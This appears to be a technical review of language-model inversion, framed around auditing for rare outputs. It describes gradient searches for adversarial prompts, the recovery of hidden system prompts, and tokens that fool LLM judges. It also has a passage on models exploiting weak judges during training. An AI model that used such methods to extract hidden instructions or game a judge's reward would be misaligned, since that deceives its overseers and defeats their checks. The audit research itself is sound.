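# Inverting language models: finding prompts that produce a given output

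## The problem of running a language model backwards

Language model inversion is the task of finding a prompt that leads a language model to produce a given piece of text. This reverses ordinary use, in which a person writes a prompt and the model continues it. The task matters mostly to auditors, the people inside or outside a company who check what a model might do before the public uses it. An auditor who wants to know whether a model could write a certain sentence can try different prompts and see whether it appears, or can start from the sentence and search for a prompt that produces it.

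The *target model* is the language model being inverted. The *target output*, y, is the fixed text, and the *prompt*, x, is whatever the target model receives before it starts generating text.

### From prompt to output

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or single characters. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Qwen 2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, has one of 151,936. Given any sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. To write a sentence, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.

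Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt yields the same output every time. Sampling draws each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can yield different outputs.

If y consists of the tokens y₁ to yₘ, the probability that sampling produces exactly y after the prompt x is a product with one factor per token:

p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(yₘ|x, y₁, …, yₘ₋₁)

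Each factor depends on the prompt and the output generated so far. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the standard term for this form, autoregressive. The product of the factors is the *likelihood* of the prompt.

If the target output is "over the lazy dog" and each word is one token, a model might give the four words probabilities of 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97 after the prompt "The quick brown fox jumps". Their product is about 0.89. After "The cat climbed", "over" might get 0.2 and "the" 0.5, but "lazy" perhaps only 0.001, which brings the product below 0.0001 even if "dog" is almost certain to follow. These figures are invented, but real probabilities are multiplied in the same way. Products of many small numbers soon become too small to handle, so researchers add logarithms instead, as Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) do in *Automatically Auditing Large Language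 Models via Discrete Optimization*.

Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can compute p(y|x) exactly for any prompt x and output y, with only one run of the model over x followed by y. The difficulty of inversion is in choosing which x to try.

### One name for two problems

Researchers use the word inversion for two tasks that are easy to confuse. One is to find any prompt that yields y. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, define it through a set of prompts, the preimage of y:

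X_y = {x : S(p(·|x), y) ≤ ε}

Here S measures how far the model's responses to x are from y, by shared words or by meaning, and ε is the tolerance. Every member of the set is a correct answer. The set may be enormous or empty.

The other task is to recover the prompt that somebody actually used. *Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses the case of companies that sell access to a model and put hidden instructions before whatever the customer types. Only the original prompt is a correct answer. When researchers test a method, they know this prompt in advance and call it the *gold prompt*.

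A prompt that always produces y but shares no words with the gold prompt succeeds for an auditor but fails for someone trying to read hidden instructions. Even a single paper can mix the two tasks. Suhail and colleagues, for example, define success by the response but also score their prompts by overlap with the original. Most of what follows concerns the auditor's task.

### Why neither is easy

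Different prompts can lead to the same output. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that has answered "Bogota". One might guess that the question was about the capital of Colombia, but it could also have been where El Dorado airport is, or which city Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada founded in 1538. The answer alone doesn't favour any of these questions. With sampling, one prompt also has many possible outputs.

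This ambiguity arises only at the last step, when decoding keeps one token and discards the rest of the probabilities. The model computes those probabilities from a list of numbers called the hidden state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard GPT-type models, with ordinary random initialisation and training, two different prompts almost surely end in different hidden states. "Almost surely" means that exceptions exist but have probability zero. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six models, in which no two prompts had the same hidden state. So the three questions about Bogotá still differ inside the model until decoding.

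*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much information about a prompt is lost when only the output text is available. The experiment tried to recover prompts of at most three tokens from a small model with 33 million parameters. With only the output text, the search found the exact prompt in 0.7% of cases from one output token and in 16.7% from a hundred. When it also had the model's scores for every token in the vocabulary, it succeeded in 94% to 99.9% of cases. The prompts were random tokens, so the search could not use knowledge of how people write to guess them, but 16.7% is still low for prompts this short.

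An auditor does not mind the ambiguity, since any working prompt will do. The next obstacle affects both tasks. A model trained from left to right gives the probability of an output after a prompt, and what one would like is the reverse, p(x|y), the probability of each prompt once the output is known. Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(x|y) = p(y|x) × p(x) / p(y)

On the right, p(x) is the *prior*, the probability of the prompt as ordinary text, which a language model can also compute. The left side is the *posterior*. The overall probability of the output, p(y), is hard to compute because it is a sum over every possible prompt. It cancels out when two prompts are compared, so ranking them takes little computation. But the model can't generate a prompt from the posterior token by token, as it generates an output. Even choosing the word just before "over the lazy dog" would require adding up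 the probabilities of all the beginnings that might precede that word.

Testing every possible prompt is infeasible for all but the shortest prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 prompts of one token and 2.5 billion of two. For ten tokens, about the length of a short sentence, there are 50,000¹⁰, or roughly 10⁴⁷. A machine that tested a trillion prompts a second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years to try them all. Qwen 2.5 has a larger vocabulary, which raises the number of ten-token prompts to about 7 × 10⁵¹. Skapars and colleagues consider brute force impractical for anything longer than a single token.

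Nearly all of these sequences are junk. If only twenty tokens could sensibly come next at each point in a sentence, there would be about 10¹³ ten-token prompts. That is still far too many to run through a large model, but it is fewer by a factor of 10³⁴, which may be why so much of the later work tries to restrict the search to ordinary language.

### Natural and degenerate prompts

A second reason to stay inside ordinary language is that many of the prompts outside it work. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for short strings that would mislead a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They found "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding those three words to the start of positive reviews cut the program's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Nobody would write those words, and a reader can infer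 very little from them about what the program has learned.

A prompt can also be readable but useless. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) points out that "over the lazy dog" has at least two good prompts, "The quick brown fox jumps" and "Repeat after me: over the lazy dog". The second would work for almost any text placed after the colon, so it shows only that the model can copy.

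A *natural prompt* is a readable prompt that a person might plausibly write, like the one about the fox. A *degenerate prompt* works but is either unreadable, like "zoning tapping fiennes", or trivial, like the request to repeat. Bayes' rule counts against an unreadable prompt because its prior is close to zero. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesPrompt* that searches return gibberish because they maximise the likelihood and leave out the prior. But a request to repeat something is ordinary English, so it passes a test of fluency, and an auditor has to exclude it by some other rule.

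The border is not sharp. When Jones, Dragan and colleagues looked for prompts that GPT-2 would complete with the names of United States senators, one result was "Russia USPS chairman", which the model completes with "Ed Markey". The words are English, and a person might type them into a search box, but it is hard to imagine anyone giving them to a language model.

### What forward testing misses

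The obvious alternative to inversion is to test the model forwards by collecting many prompts, running them and reading the outputs. This is the better method for common behaviour, since it also shows how often the behaviour occurs, but it fails when the behaviour is rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) explains that if a behaviour is much rarer than one in n, then n random prompts will almost always show no case of it, so the tester cannot tell a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

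If one prompt in a billion produces a certain output, an auditor who runs a million random prompts has about one chance in a thousand of seeing it. A service that answers a billion similar requests will produce it once on average. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can therefore look safe in a small trial and then misbehave at full scale. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) places events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ beyond the reach of plain sampling, and remarks that large-scale use can turn them into "eventual certainties".

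Human testers miss failures partly by chance. Jones, Dragan and colleagues add that the prompts behind a failure are often counterintuitive, so a tester would not think of them however long the test went on. A search that starts from the output does not require anyone to think of the prompt first.

Jones, Tong and colleagues forecast unwanted behaviour instead of searching for prompts that produce a chosen text. They measure how likely each query in a test is to bring out the behaviour, then extrapolate from the highest of these probabilities to as many as a thousand times more queries. This lets them estimate how soon the behaviour is likely to appear. Inversion cannot do this, because a prompt that works may be one that no user will ever type, but it does give developers a specific prompt they can run again, study and use to fix the problem. Searching can still fail when the target is rare.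 Parulekar and Liu note that for the rarest targets, estimators that search through input text often find no triggering input and report a probability of zero.

### A short history

The methods began as attacks on text classifiers. The search by Wallace and colleagues in 2019 built on HotFlip, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of swapping one token for another. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of search to draw out information a model has already learned. Its best prompt for judging film reviews with the model RoBERTa ended in "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally" and reached 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a sensible prompt written by hand. In the discussion under *larger language models may disappoint you*, a November 2021 essay by the blogger nostalgebraist, readers wondered whether a GPT model could be run in reverse. One commenter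 replied that training on reversed text would work. Another saw no way to reverse an existing model short of trying all 50,000 or so tokens for each position.

Three lines of work began in 2023. Jones, Dragan and colleagues published ARCA, a token-by-token search that Skapars and colleagues credit as the first proposal to audit a language model by inversion. Pfau, Infanger and colleagues, in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors using Reverse Language Models*, trained a model on text in reverse order, much as the forum had imagined, and reported that it found natural prompts for specified outputs more effectively than gradient methods did. Morris and colleagues recovered 27% of hidden prompts exactly from the next-token probabilities of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. In 2025, *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, by Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues,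 improved on that result by using probabilities from several generation steps instead of one. Li and colleagues, also in 2025, trained a second language model to propose prompts for the target model. The methods of 2026 return to the older ideas with better tools. Suhail and colleagues train a reverse-order model from scratch on text written by the target model, while Nando Tezoh and colleagues use a reverse model only to supply a starting point for sampling prompts from the posterior.

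## Setting the target and the test of success

All the methods in this history look for a prompt that works, but researchers have defined "works" in different ways. They also differ on which working prompts to reject, what makes a sensible target, and how much of the target model a search may use. A reported success rate depends on all of these choices.

### When a prompt counts as working

The simplest test is to run the prompt with greedy decoding and compare the result with the target output, y. Jones and colleagues, who proposed the ARCA search, require every token to match. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, also count a prompt as successful if the model writes the target and then keeps writing. When they targeted a sentence about a genus of worms, the model wrote it and added a remark about the worms' common name. An auditor who wants the model to stop after y can add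 the end-of-text token to the end of the target.

Exact comparison counts near misses as failures. One of Cherepanova and Zou's targets described *Moskva* as the last studio album of the Russian pop group Glukoza. The first ten words of the model's output matched, but the output then named a post-hardcore band called Glintshake. The definition by Suhail and colleagues includes a tolerance that permits a test based on shared words. Such a test would score this output as close to a success, although the two sentences make different claims. Looser tests make more sense when the wording is unimportant.

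A yes-or-no test also gives a search no way to tell whether it is getting closer. Jones and colleagues therefore maximise the likelihood, p(y|x), which can rise gradually as the prompt improves. Once it passes 0.5, greedy decoding must produce y. The likelihood is a product with one factor per token of y, and no factor exceeds 1, so the product can't be larger than its smallest factor. If the product is above 0.5, so is every factor. At the first position, y₁ then has more than half of the probability and all the other tokens together have less than half, so greedy decoding picks y₁. The second factor is the probability of y₂ after x and y₁, which is exactly the text the model now has before it. Greedy decoding therefore picks y₂ as well, and the argument repeats up to yₘ. (At exactly 0.5, another token could tie.)

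With factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the likelihood is 0.504, so greedy decoding is guaranteed to write y. A prompt can also pass the greedy test at a much lower likelihood. Factors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 give only 0.06, but greedy decoding still writes y if the most likely alternative tokens at the three positions have probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. A higher likelihood doesn't always bring a prompt closer to passing. Factors of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.324, but greedy decoding picks the wrong last token if an alternative there has a probability of 0.5. Jones and colleagues report that their prompts often pass the greedy test at likelihoods far below one half.

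*GPT, But Backwards*, by Skapars and colleagues, uses a score that follows greedy decoding more closely. At each position, they subtract the target token's probability from that of the model's most likely token, then add up the differences. Ties aside, the total is zero exactly when greedy decoding gives y. The score is 0 for the prompt with a likelihood of 0.06, and 0.1 for the prompt with a likelihood of 0.324.

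The choice between the two tests depends on how people will use the model. Skapars and colleagues note that greedy decoding is uncommon in deployed systems, which usually sample. Under sampling, the prompt with a likelihood of 0.06 would produce y only about six times in a hundred, even though it passes the greedy test. But a threshold of 0.5 is hard to meet for long targets. For a 20-token target, the token probabilities would have to average about 0.97. An audit can avoid choosing by reporting both the greedy result and the likelihood.

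Researchers who know the gold prompt x can use its probability of producing the target output y as the threshold for success. In *Was it Slander?*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2024) call a prompt x′ a weak inversion if p(y|x′) ≥ p(y|x). Li and colleagues apply the same standard to 4,096 continuations of web text. This threshold adjusts to the difficulty of the target, so researchers don't have to choose a number themselves. But it is of little use in an audit, where there may be no gold prompt.

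The gold prompt's likelihood of producing the target can also be very low. After "Your face is pretty.", GPT-2 has a probability of about six in a million of writing "Your face is ugly". If "Your face is pretty." were the gold prompt, a prompt that produced the target once in 100,000 runs would pass. The comparison also doesn't include fluency. The search in *Was it Slander?* raised the probability to 0.391 with a string of English fragments and Japanese characters. Nando Tezoh and colleagues call such a string a pseudoprompt, meaning one that makes the target at least as likely as the gold prompt does, while its own fluency is close to zero.

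### Ruling out copies

Copying the target into the prompt is an easy way to pass a likelihood test. *Was it Slander?* tried this on 30 exchanges from a chat dataset, using a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a set of candidate prompts and keeps the better ones. Starting from random text, the search found weak inversions in 31% of cases. Starting from copies of the target, 86% passed before any search and 99% passed afterwards. The search never recovered an original prompt. The final prompts kept most of the target and surrounded it with often unreadable text, and Skapars and colleagues suspect that this text was there to make the model repeat the target.

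Jones and colleagues forbid the prompt and the output to share any token. A prompt could still copy a word by changing its capitalization or ending, so they add a stricter check for longer prompt tokens. They convert each one to lower case and reject it if an output token begins with it, or if it begins with all but the last letter of an output token. For the target word "governor", this rules out "Governor", "governors" and "govern", but not "governing". Very short tokens only have to differ from those in the output.

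Jones and colleagues found that this matched their intuitive idea of overlap, and for short targets such as names it probably does little harm. But it also rejects unrelated words, such as "oven" when the target contains "over". A version that ignored capitals throughout would reject "The quick brown fox jumps" as a prompt for "over the lazy dog", because both contain "the". The problem is worse for longer targets. The obvious way to get a sentence about the footballer Marouane Chamakh is to ask who he is, but no question that names him is allowed.

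The rule also allows some copies. A prompt that gives "over the lazy dog" in French and asks for an English translation supplies the whole answer without sharing a word with it. In *Was it Slander?*, searches starting from the target with synonyms substituted still averaged 63% weak inversion, and those starting from a paraphrase averaged 73%, though both figures varied widely between runs.

Some searches find prompts that copy little of the target. Cherepanova and Zou did not forbid copying, yet their 20-token prompts contained only about two tokens of the target on average, and prompts that contained more did not succeed significantly more often. They also compared their successful prompts with the plain request "Repeat this sentence:" followed by the target. For Wikipedia sentences, the smaller Llama 2 chat model gave each target token a typical probability of about 0.55 after their prompts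 and 0.15 after the request. With Vicuna, a model tuned on conversations that users had shared, the request gave the higher probability, 0.91 against 0.77, so whether copying is the easiest solution depends on the model.

Li and colleagues allow copies but add two terms to the objective, which reward variety among the prompts and fluency. Their trained models learn repetition quickly, but the added terms make it one strategy among several. Jones and colleagues sometimes restrict the prompt in other ways. They search for prompts that produce senators' names both with any token allowed and with only lower-case tokens allowed, because many of the nonsensical results are lists of capitalised words. In other experiments they fix the prompt's opening words, such as "She said".

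### Choosing the target

Long targets are much harder to reach. Cherepanova and Zou gave their search 1,000 steps to find each 20-token prompt. For targets of up to ten tokens, it succeeded in 91% of cases on the smaller Vicuna model and 71% on the smaller Llama 2 model. Above 22 tokens, the rates fell below 20% and 10%, respectively. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that the prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the output, after which the model relies more and more on what it has already written. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised success on Llama 2 from 40% to 67% for Wikipedia sentences and from 29% to 47% for news headlines.

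Very short targets are easy to hit but reveal little about the prompt. When the text-only search in *GPT, But Backwards* had a single output token to match, 98.2% of the prompts that passed were not the original. The figure fell to 15% with 25 output tokens and to zero with 50. An auditor can use any of those prompts, but finding one explains little if many unrelated prompts lead to the same token. Names are a good compromise because they are short and specific. For the target "Rick Scott", Jones and colleagues found "Florida governor", which shows that GPT-2 had retained an outdated fact.

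The target should also be something the model might plausibly write. Cherepanova and Zou tried strings of random tokens and succeeded with fewer than 3%. Success was lower on collections of real text with higher average perplexity, but there was no clear trend from one text to the next. With only a handful of collections, the difference could come from something else, such as length or genre. Their best evidence comes from a test in which they kept the targets fixed and changed the model. They wrote 60 factual statements about the Harry Potter books and searched for prompts on Llama 2 and on a version that other researchers had trained to forget the books. Success fell from 66% to 36%, while the average perplexity of the statements rose from 3.19 to 4.28.

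Some targets may have no solution under greedy decoding, where a prompt works only if every token of the target is the model's first choice. Jones and colleagues therefore also report a success rate computed over only the targets that at least one run of any method reached. Li and colleagues avoid the problem in their web-text test by generating the targets with the target model, which guarantees that each has at least one working prompt. An auditor who makes up a sentence has no such guarantee, so success rates from tests of this kind are probably too optimistic for audits.

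### Specifying a property instead of a text

Auditors often care about a kind of output and not about its exact words. They might want to know, for example, whether a French prompt can lead to an English reply. Jones and colleagues express such a goal as a score φ(x, y), which here adds a measure of how French the prompt is to a measure of how English the output is. They then search for the prompt and the output together:

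maximise φ(x, y) + λ log p(y|x)

The weight λ sets how much the likelihood counts. The search changes one token at a time, in either the prompt x or the output y, and stops when greedy decoding from x produces y and φ is high enough.

When the search can change the output y as well as the prompt, it can move y directly towards English and then look for a prompt that produces it. A search that changed only the prompt would run the model and score the output, but for rare behaviour nearly every prompt would score badly, which would give the search little guidance.

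Li and colleagues describe the wanted output with a question and an answer, and use a language model to judge whether a response fits. They train one model to propose a response that the judge should accept, and another to propose a prompt that would produce that response. In their early experiments, this did much better than optimising the prompt directly for the judge's score. To get the target model to express the belief that the colour red angers bulls, their system asked which visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke the bull. The target model replied that the cape's movement and colour are meant to stimulate the animal's instinct to attack.

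When the target is an exact output, a program can test for success by comparing two strings, so the search has no scoring errors to exploit. A classifier or a judge makes mistakes, and a search that maximises its score will tend to find them. When Jones and colleagues used a neural network to score how toxic an output was, the search returned text that scored highly but wasn't what they wanted. They replaced the network with a unigram model, which scores each token separately and adds up the results, so an odd combination of tokens can't raise the score. However, this score ignores context. For example, their search for French prompts returned "faire affluent lieu versdu", which GPT-2 continued with "is of the poor". Most of the pieces are French, but together they don't form a French sentence.

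Language models can also be easy to fool as judges. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave judges a question, the correct answer and a response with no content. On one set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B accepted a lone colon as correct 77% of the time and GPT-4o 5% of the time. They accepted the words "Thought process:" 73% and 29% of the time, respectively. Claude 4 and OpenAI's o1 stayed below 5% on that set. Leaving the question out of the judge's instructions reliably helped, as did training a judge on 20,000 empty opening sentences labelled as wrong. Asking the judge to reason first or taking a majority vote did not reliably help.

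Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but the problem remains. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tries to predict which of a judge's weaknesses a model will exploit in training. It bases the prediction on how often the judge accepts an empty string and how often the model writes that string. If a judge accepts a string 10% of the time and the model produces it in 4% of its responses, the model earns roughly one undeserved reward per training step, or about 300 over the run. In the same study, a model exploited an artificially weakened judge at about that scale. A search for prompts may depend less on luck, since it follows the score instead of waiting for the model to happen on an accepted response.

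A judge can also correctly find that an output matches the rubric even when the output doesn't show the behavior the rubric was meant to test. One of Li and colleagues' rubrics describes the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. The prompt they found is a first-person account by someone who has just been bitten, and the target model replied by explaining how the transformation works. They list this as a hallucination, but it reads more like role-play, so it is weak evidence that the model would give the false answer to a plain question.

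### What the search can use

Gradient methods need the model's weights, which outsiders have only if the developer publishes them. Other methods need only the likelihood of a chosen output, and some need only the output text. Skapars and colleagues list OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek among the companies whose interfaces can return token probabilities. An auditor who sees only text can check for a greedy match if the service allows greedy decoding, but must run the prompt many times to estimate p(y|x).

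When someone tries to recover a hidden prompt, their access to the model is separate from what they know about the output. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) assumes that this person has full access to the weights but sees only the text that the hidden prompt produced. This can happen in practice, because companies such as DeepSeek publish their weights and also run the models as a web service. An auditor, by contrast, writes the prompts and so can get the same kinds of information from the model for every prompt.

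| What is available | To find any prompt that gives y | To recover the prompt somebody used |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Gradient search (Jones and colleagues; Skapars and colleagues, 2025) | The same kind of search, best when the original output's token probabilities are also known (Skapars and colleagues, 2025) |
| Likelihood of any chosen output | Genetic search (Skapars and colleagues, 2024); inverse model trained with the likelihood as reward (Li and colleagues); sampling from the posterior, which also needs the prior (Nando Tezoh and colleagues) | Genetic search, with no exact recoveries in the 2024 tests |
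| Next-token probabilities after the hidden prompt | Not needed | Inverse model trained on these probabilities (Morris and colleagues; Nazir and colleagues) |
| Hidden states | Not needed | Exact recovery, one token at a time (Nikolaou and colleagues) |
| Text only | Reverse-order model trained on the target model's own text (Suhail and colleagues) | The same model, from a single response |

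## Searching token by token with gradients

An auditor who has the target model's weights can compute the gradient of log p(y|x), as well as test prompts and compare their likelihoods. The gradient indicates how the likelihood of the target output y would change if the prompt x changed slightly. But a prompt is made of discrete tokens, so it can't change by arbitrarily small amounts; there is no word halfway between "cat" and "fox", for example.

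### Ranking every swap at once

The model first replaces each token v with its embedding, e_v, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations. The smallest GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per token. Its later calculations work with any list of 768 numbers, even one that isn't the embedding of a real token, and log p(y|x) changes smoothly as the numbers change.

This gives a cheap estimate of what a swap would do. Suppose the prompt has the token u at some position, and let g be the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to the embedding there. Replacing u with v moves the embedding by e_v − e_u, so to a first approximation:

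log p(y|x with v) ≈ log p(y|x) + (e_v − e_u) · g

The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. Everything except e_v · g is the same for all candidates, so this one number is enough to rank them. Computing g takes one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass (which works back through the network from the output). Together they give the gradient at every position in the prompt. By comparison, exact testing of every one-token change to a ten-token GPT-2 prompt would take 502,560 forward passes.

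The estimate is rough, so most methods use it only to shortlist the k most promising swaps. They then run the model on each resulting prompt, keep the best one and repeat from that prompt.

As an example with invented numbers, take the prompt "The quick brown cat jumps" and the target "over the lazy dog". Suppose only five words can fill the fourth position and each embedding has two numbers. The prompt gives the target a probability of 0.02, whose logarithm is −3.9, and the gradient at "cat" is g = (1, 2).

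| Word | Embedding | e_v · g | Estimated log-likelihood | Exact log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | (2, 1) | 4 | −0.9 | −3.0 |
| fox | (1, 1) | 3 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| cat (current) | (1, 0) | 1 | −3.9 | −3.9 |
| quickly | (−1, 0) | −1 | −5.9 | not computed |
| bread | (0, −1) | −2 | −6.9 | not computed |

The estimate puts "rabbit" first. With k = 2, the program runs the model on "rabbit" and "fox" and finds that the target has a probability of only 0.05 after "rabbit" but 0.89 after "fox", so it keeps "fox". With k = 1, it would have kept "rabbit".

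The gradient often misranks token swaps. *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (2024) compared the gradient's ranking with the true one and found that the gradient ranked the best swap first only 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time. These measurements come from text retrieval, so the figures may differ for a model that generates text, but they suggest why a search should test several candidates instead of only the gradient's first choice.

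A search that changes one token at a time can also get stuck. To get from "New York" to "Los Angeles", it has to pass through "Los York" or "New Angeles", and if both score worse than "New York", it stays there. Testing more candidates for each position doesn't help, though restarting from another random prompt may.

### HotFlip and AutoPrompt

In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) used the estimate to find single letters whose replacement would mislead a program that sorts news stories by topic. In a story about the centenary of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the program's label from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

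HotFlip represents each letter as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 for that letter and a 0 for every other letter. The gradient with respect to this vector has one entry per letter, and the estimated effect of a swap is the new letter's entry minus the old one's. If the model uses embeddings, the entry for a token v is e_v · g, so this is the same calculation as in the table. To make several changes, HotFlip keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each step and extends all of them. It adds up the estimated effects of the swaps instead of checking each swap exactly.

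AutoPrompt added the exact check. Shin and colleagues wanted a few tokens that would help a model judge any film review, so they computed the gradient over a batch of reviews. They took the 10 or 100 tokens with the highest dot products and tested each on a second batch, which presumably helps to avoid tokens that suit only the first. Inversion needs no batches, because there is one prompt and one target. Each step then takes a forward and a backward pass to rank the tokens, and k forward passes to check the k shortlisted ones. The total computation grows when people also have to tune the settings. For film reviews, trying different shortlist sizes and prompt lengths took two days on eight graphics cards.

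### Searching between the tokens

Two other methods search the space between embeddings and return to real tokens later. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) describes GBDA (gradient-based distributional attack). For each position in the prompt, GBDA assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary and feeds the model the weighted average of their embeddings. In the example above, a blend of 70% "fox" and 30% "cat" has the embedding (1, 0.7). The probabilities can change gradually, so ordinary gradient descent can adjust every position in the prompt at once.

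A blend can score well even when no real token does. GBDA therefore adds random noise to the weights before turning them into probabilities, so that each noisy blend resembles a random draw of one token. A temperature setting controls how close the resemblance is. When the optimisation ends, the program draws real tokens from the final probabilities and tests them, drawing again if they fail. Guo and colleagues built the method to fool classifiers while keeping the text fluent, so they also needed a way to score a blend's fluency. At each position, a language model gives every token a log-probability, and the score averages these using the blend's weights.

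*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) proposes PEZ, which works with one point per position instead of a blend. The obvious method, moving the point along the gradient and then snapping it to the nearest real embedding, gets stuck if the steps are small, because the point snaps back to where it started. For example, with a step size of 0.1, the gradient (1, 2) moves "cat" from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0.2). The nearest word is still "cat", so the search returns to (1, 0) and repeats the same step forever.

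PEZ avoids this by keeping the unsnapped point. It computes the gradient at the nearest real token but applies the step to the unsnapped point, which moves to (1.2, 0.4) and then to (1.3, 0.6). The nearest token is now "fox", so PEZ computes the next gradient at "fox". The idea comes from training neural networks whose weights can take only a few values. Snapping only once, after a long search between real tokens, works badly because even an excellent prompt found that way usually loses much of its effect when snapped.

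Wen and colleagues developed PEZ largely for describing pictures. Given a photograph, it searches for words whose representation matches that of the image. For a picture of a camp under the night sky, it found a prompt that included "milkyway" and "campfire" along with some gibberish.

### Swaps at random positions

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Andy Zou and colleagues published in 2023, returns to swaps between real tokens. Nando Tezoh and colleagues used it to look for quiz questions when only the answer was known. They took 371 question-and-answer pairs from a public dataset called NQ-Open and a Llama model with one billion parameters, which they had trained further on other questions from the dataset. For each answer, GCG searched for a ten-token prompt by repeating three operations:

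1. Compute the gradient at all ten positions and list the k tokens with the best dot products for each.
2. Create a batch of new prompts, each of which differs from the current one in a single token. Choose the position at random, and choose the new token at random from that position's list.
3. Run the model on the whole batch and keep the prompt that gives the answer the highest likelihood.

A search that picks one position per step can waste the step if no swap there helps, and it may pick the same position again next time. GCG compares swaps at many positions before choosing a swap. Drawing tokens at random from the list, instead of taking the top few, probably does little harm because the order within the list is so unreliable.

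On average, GCG's prompts made the answers considerably more likely than the real questions did, but they did not look like questions. One prompt for "Sebastian Vettel" starts with "Bin whose_copy accused Plantae" and ends with "Trading driver". GCG also did not succeed every time. In another search, the real question was who the youngest Formula 1 world champion is, but GCG's prompt apparently made the model answer "Klaus Maria Brandauer", the name of an Austrian actor. With PEZ's prompts, the likelihoods of the answers were closer to those with the real questions, but the prompts were no more readable. One contains "championships tyres gearbox Sebastian Václav Adams", and the answer listed for it is "Václav Adams".

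### ARCA

ARCA stands for autoregressive randomized coordinate ascent. Coordinate ascent improves one variable at a time while holding the others fixed, and here the variables are tokens. Jones and colleagues designed ARCA for audits, including those where the search can change the output as well as the prompt. Its two innovations concern the ranking.

The first is to average the gradient over random tokens. AutoPrompt takes the gradient at the token that currently fills the position. A gradient is a slope, and the slope at "cat" says little about what happens far from "cat". ARCA puts 32 random tokens into the position one after another, computes the gradient for each and ranks the vocabulary by the dot product with the average:

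score(v) = e_v · (g₁ + g₂ + … + g₃₂) / 32

In the toy example, suppose the two random words are "rabbit", where the gradient is (−2, 1), and "bread", where it is (1, 2). The average is (−0.5, 1.5). The dot products are 1 for "fox", 0.5 for "rabbit" and "quickly", −0.5 for "cat" and −1.5 for "bread", so "fox" ranks first. The slope at "cat" pointed towards "rabbit" and beyond, but the slope at "rabbit" shows that this goes too far. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging works because it reduces noise and better approximates the likelihood across the whole vocabulary. The extra computing time is moderate, since the program can process all 32 gradients as one batch.

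The second innovation applies when the search changes a token of the output. Suppose it wants to put v at position i of an output with m tokens. The log-likelihood then splits into two parts:

log p(y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, v | x) + log p(yᵢ₊₁, …, yₘ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, v)

The first part is the probability that the model outputs v after the text before it. The second is the probability of the remaining output given the text up to and including v. The model takes v as input, and so uses its embedding, only when computing the second part. In the first, v only determines which entry to look up in the model's list of next-token probabilities. A gradient with respect to the embedding therefore leaves out the first part, and it is zero for the last token of the output, which has no second part.

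But the first part needs no estimate, because one forward pass over the text before position i gives the exact probability of every possible next token. ARCA adds these exact values, which Jones and colleagues call the autoregressive term, to the averaged linear estimate of the second part. If the audit also scores the text by a property such as its language, that score normally goes into the linear estimate too. When the score is a simple sum over tokens, the program can instead compute it exactly for the whole vocabulary in advance.

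The full search proceeds as follows:

1. Fill the prompt with random tokens. If the output is free, fill it with random tokens as well.
2. At the first position, rank the vocabulary with the averaged gradient. For an output token, add the autoregressive term.
3. Run the model on the 32 highest-ranked tokens and put the best one into the position.
4. Stop if greedy decoding from the prompt now gives the output and any required property is present. Otherwise move to the next position, starting again from the beginning after the last.
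5. Give up after 50 rounds.

In the published pseudocode, the candidates in step 3 don't necessarily include the position's current token. A step can therefore make the prompt worse, which may sometimes help the search escape a local optimum.

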